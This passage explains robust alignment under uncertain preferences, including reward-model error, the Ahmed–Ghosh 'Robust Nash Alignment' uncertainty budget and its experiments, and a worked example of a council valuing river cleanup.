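| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% |

The two methods had about the same average reward, so the extra safety came with little loss of reward. The GPT-2 test is more informative because it used a separate, larger reward model to determine which answers were really better. That model could still share some errors with the ten small ones. In the other tests, a language model gave each answer a range of scores, and the researchers drew the training reward at random from that range and used its midpoint as the truth. The errors therefore averaged zero by design, so these tests couldn't show what happens when the whole range is too high or too low.

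### A budget for uncertain preferences

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, protect a language model against errors in the preferences themselves. For each pair of possible answers, let p* be the estimated probability that people prefer one to the other, and let p be the true probability. The uncertainty set contains all preferences for which

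Σ [p ln(p/p*) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p*))] ≤ ρ,

where the sum runs over all pairs. Like Γ, the number ρ caps a total deviation, so a large error about one pair leaves less room for errors about the others. Small majorities are cheap to overturn. Changing an estimate from 52% to 50% uses 0.0008 of the budget, while changing one from 80% to 50% uses 0.22, nearly 280 times as much.

The language model is then trained to do well against the strongest competitor under the least favourable preferences in the set. This guarantees that, if the true preferences lie in the set, people prefer the model's answers to any competitor's at least as often as in the worst case, apart from an adjustment for staying close to the original model.

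The certificate contains no probability, so any probability has to come from the choice of ρ. Ahmed and colleagues expect experts or users to choose ρ, but they mention that one could also calculate it from the number of comparisons, so that the set contains all statistically plausible preferences. With three possible answers and 100 independent comparisons of each pair, a standard approximation gives a ρ of about 0.06 for 99% coverage. That coverage would be a frequency guarantee about the population that made the comparisons. It wouldn't extend to later users with different preferences, even with more comparisons from the original population.

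Ahmed and colleagues tested the approach in three experiments, which they say illustrate the method but do not verify any guarantee. The simplest used 60 artificial problems with three answers each, where one answer beat another by only a few percentage points. Robust training improved the worst case on all 60 problems when the training budget matched the test budget. But with a training budget of 0.4 and a test budget of 0.05, it did worse than ordinary training on every problem. Too large a budget can therefore worsen results if the preferences are close to the estimates.

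In the second experiment, Ahmed and colleagues used 8,000 prompts based on film reviews and three "annotator groups", which were scoring rules, not people. The rules favoured detailed, short or balanced texts. For every combination of budgets, the robust model beat the ordinary one under at least 76.6% of the sampled mixtures of the three rules, averaged over the prompts. It did best with the smallest training budgets.

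The last experiment used summaries of online posts. Three language models that had played no part in the training judged 1,000 pairs of summaries for each of two training budgets. They preferred the robust model's summaries 58–73% of the time in five of the six comparisons, and the sixth was a tie at 49%. The judges' preferences may not have been in the uncertainty set, so the results suggest that the method can help even when its certificate doesn't apply. The results don't show how often a set of a given size contains real people's preferences.

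### Decisions that the questions didn't cover

Coverage also depends on how well the questions represent the later decision. Suppose the council answers 50 questions about projects of up to 3 kilometres, and it truly values each of those kilometres at 5 healthy years. The analyst's set again runs from about 4.25 to 5.75, so the 6-kilometre project appears to be worth at least 25.5 healthy years. But the council may care less about cleaning more of the river once some of it is clean. If each of the last three kilometres is worth only 3 healthy years, the whole project is worth 24 and fails. The answers were unbiased and the set covered the true rate for the first three kilometres, but the analyst wrongly assumed that the same rate applied to all six.

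An analyst could include some larger projects in the questionnaire and check whether a single rate still fits. This check is harder when the later decision is unlike anything people have considered, such as whether to create a new kind of animal. People's answers to everyday questions may be poor evidence of how they would value creating one, and nobody can sample future decisions to make the questions representative.

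A wrong model of mistakes can mislead in a similar way. Chen and Liu warn that their estimates may lose efficiency if the random errors depend on the options or don't follow the assumed distribution. The estimates could also be biased, which would be worse. For example, if people are drawn to options described as certain, regardless of how much they value the outcomes, the model will treat this attraction as part of their utility function, and more answers would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

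Finally, the council may have no exact exchange rate for the set to cover. If it has no preference on any of the 50 questions and tosses a coin each time, about half its answers contradict any given rate. With a cap of 11, the set is empty more than 99% of the time, which would at least alert the analyst. But the council might settle these questions by habit, such as always siding with the project that benefits more voters. Its answers could then be very consistent and fit a narrow range of rates. The procedure would have good coverage of the rate implied by the habit, even though the council has no such view about what a river is worth.
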